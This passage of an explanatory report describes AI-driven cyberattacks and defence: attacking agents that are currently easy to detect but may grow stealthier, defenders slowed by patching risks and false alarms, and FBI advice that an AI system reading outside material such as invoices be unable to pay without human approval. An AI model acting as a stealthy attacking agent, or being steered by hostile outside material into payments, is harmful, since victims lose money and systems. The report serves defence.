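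Attacking agents that try everything in quick succession leave many traces, which also helps automatic detection. Current attacks are therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future software may be stealthier.

Responding to a warning or installing a patch is harder to speed up. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker may face no consequences if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company that installs a faulty patch may shut down its own business. Johnson writes that a series of outages in the United States in November seemed to come partly from organizations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found.

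People still limit how fast both attackers and defenders can work. Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that defenders have to deal with false alarms as well as real attacks and newly found flaws. The Israeli company Sygnia, which helps victims recover, had to turn away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. When one American victim agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," because their software could break into companies faster than they could collect the money.

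The FBI recommends that organizations automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers, and have staff review these steps afterwards. But it recommends that an AI system that reads outside material, such as invoices, be unable to start a payment until a person has approved it. Reversibility is a sensible reason for the difference, though the FBI doesn't cite it. Staff can reconnect a computer that a program isolated by mistake, but a company may never recover a payment to a forger.
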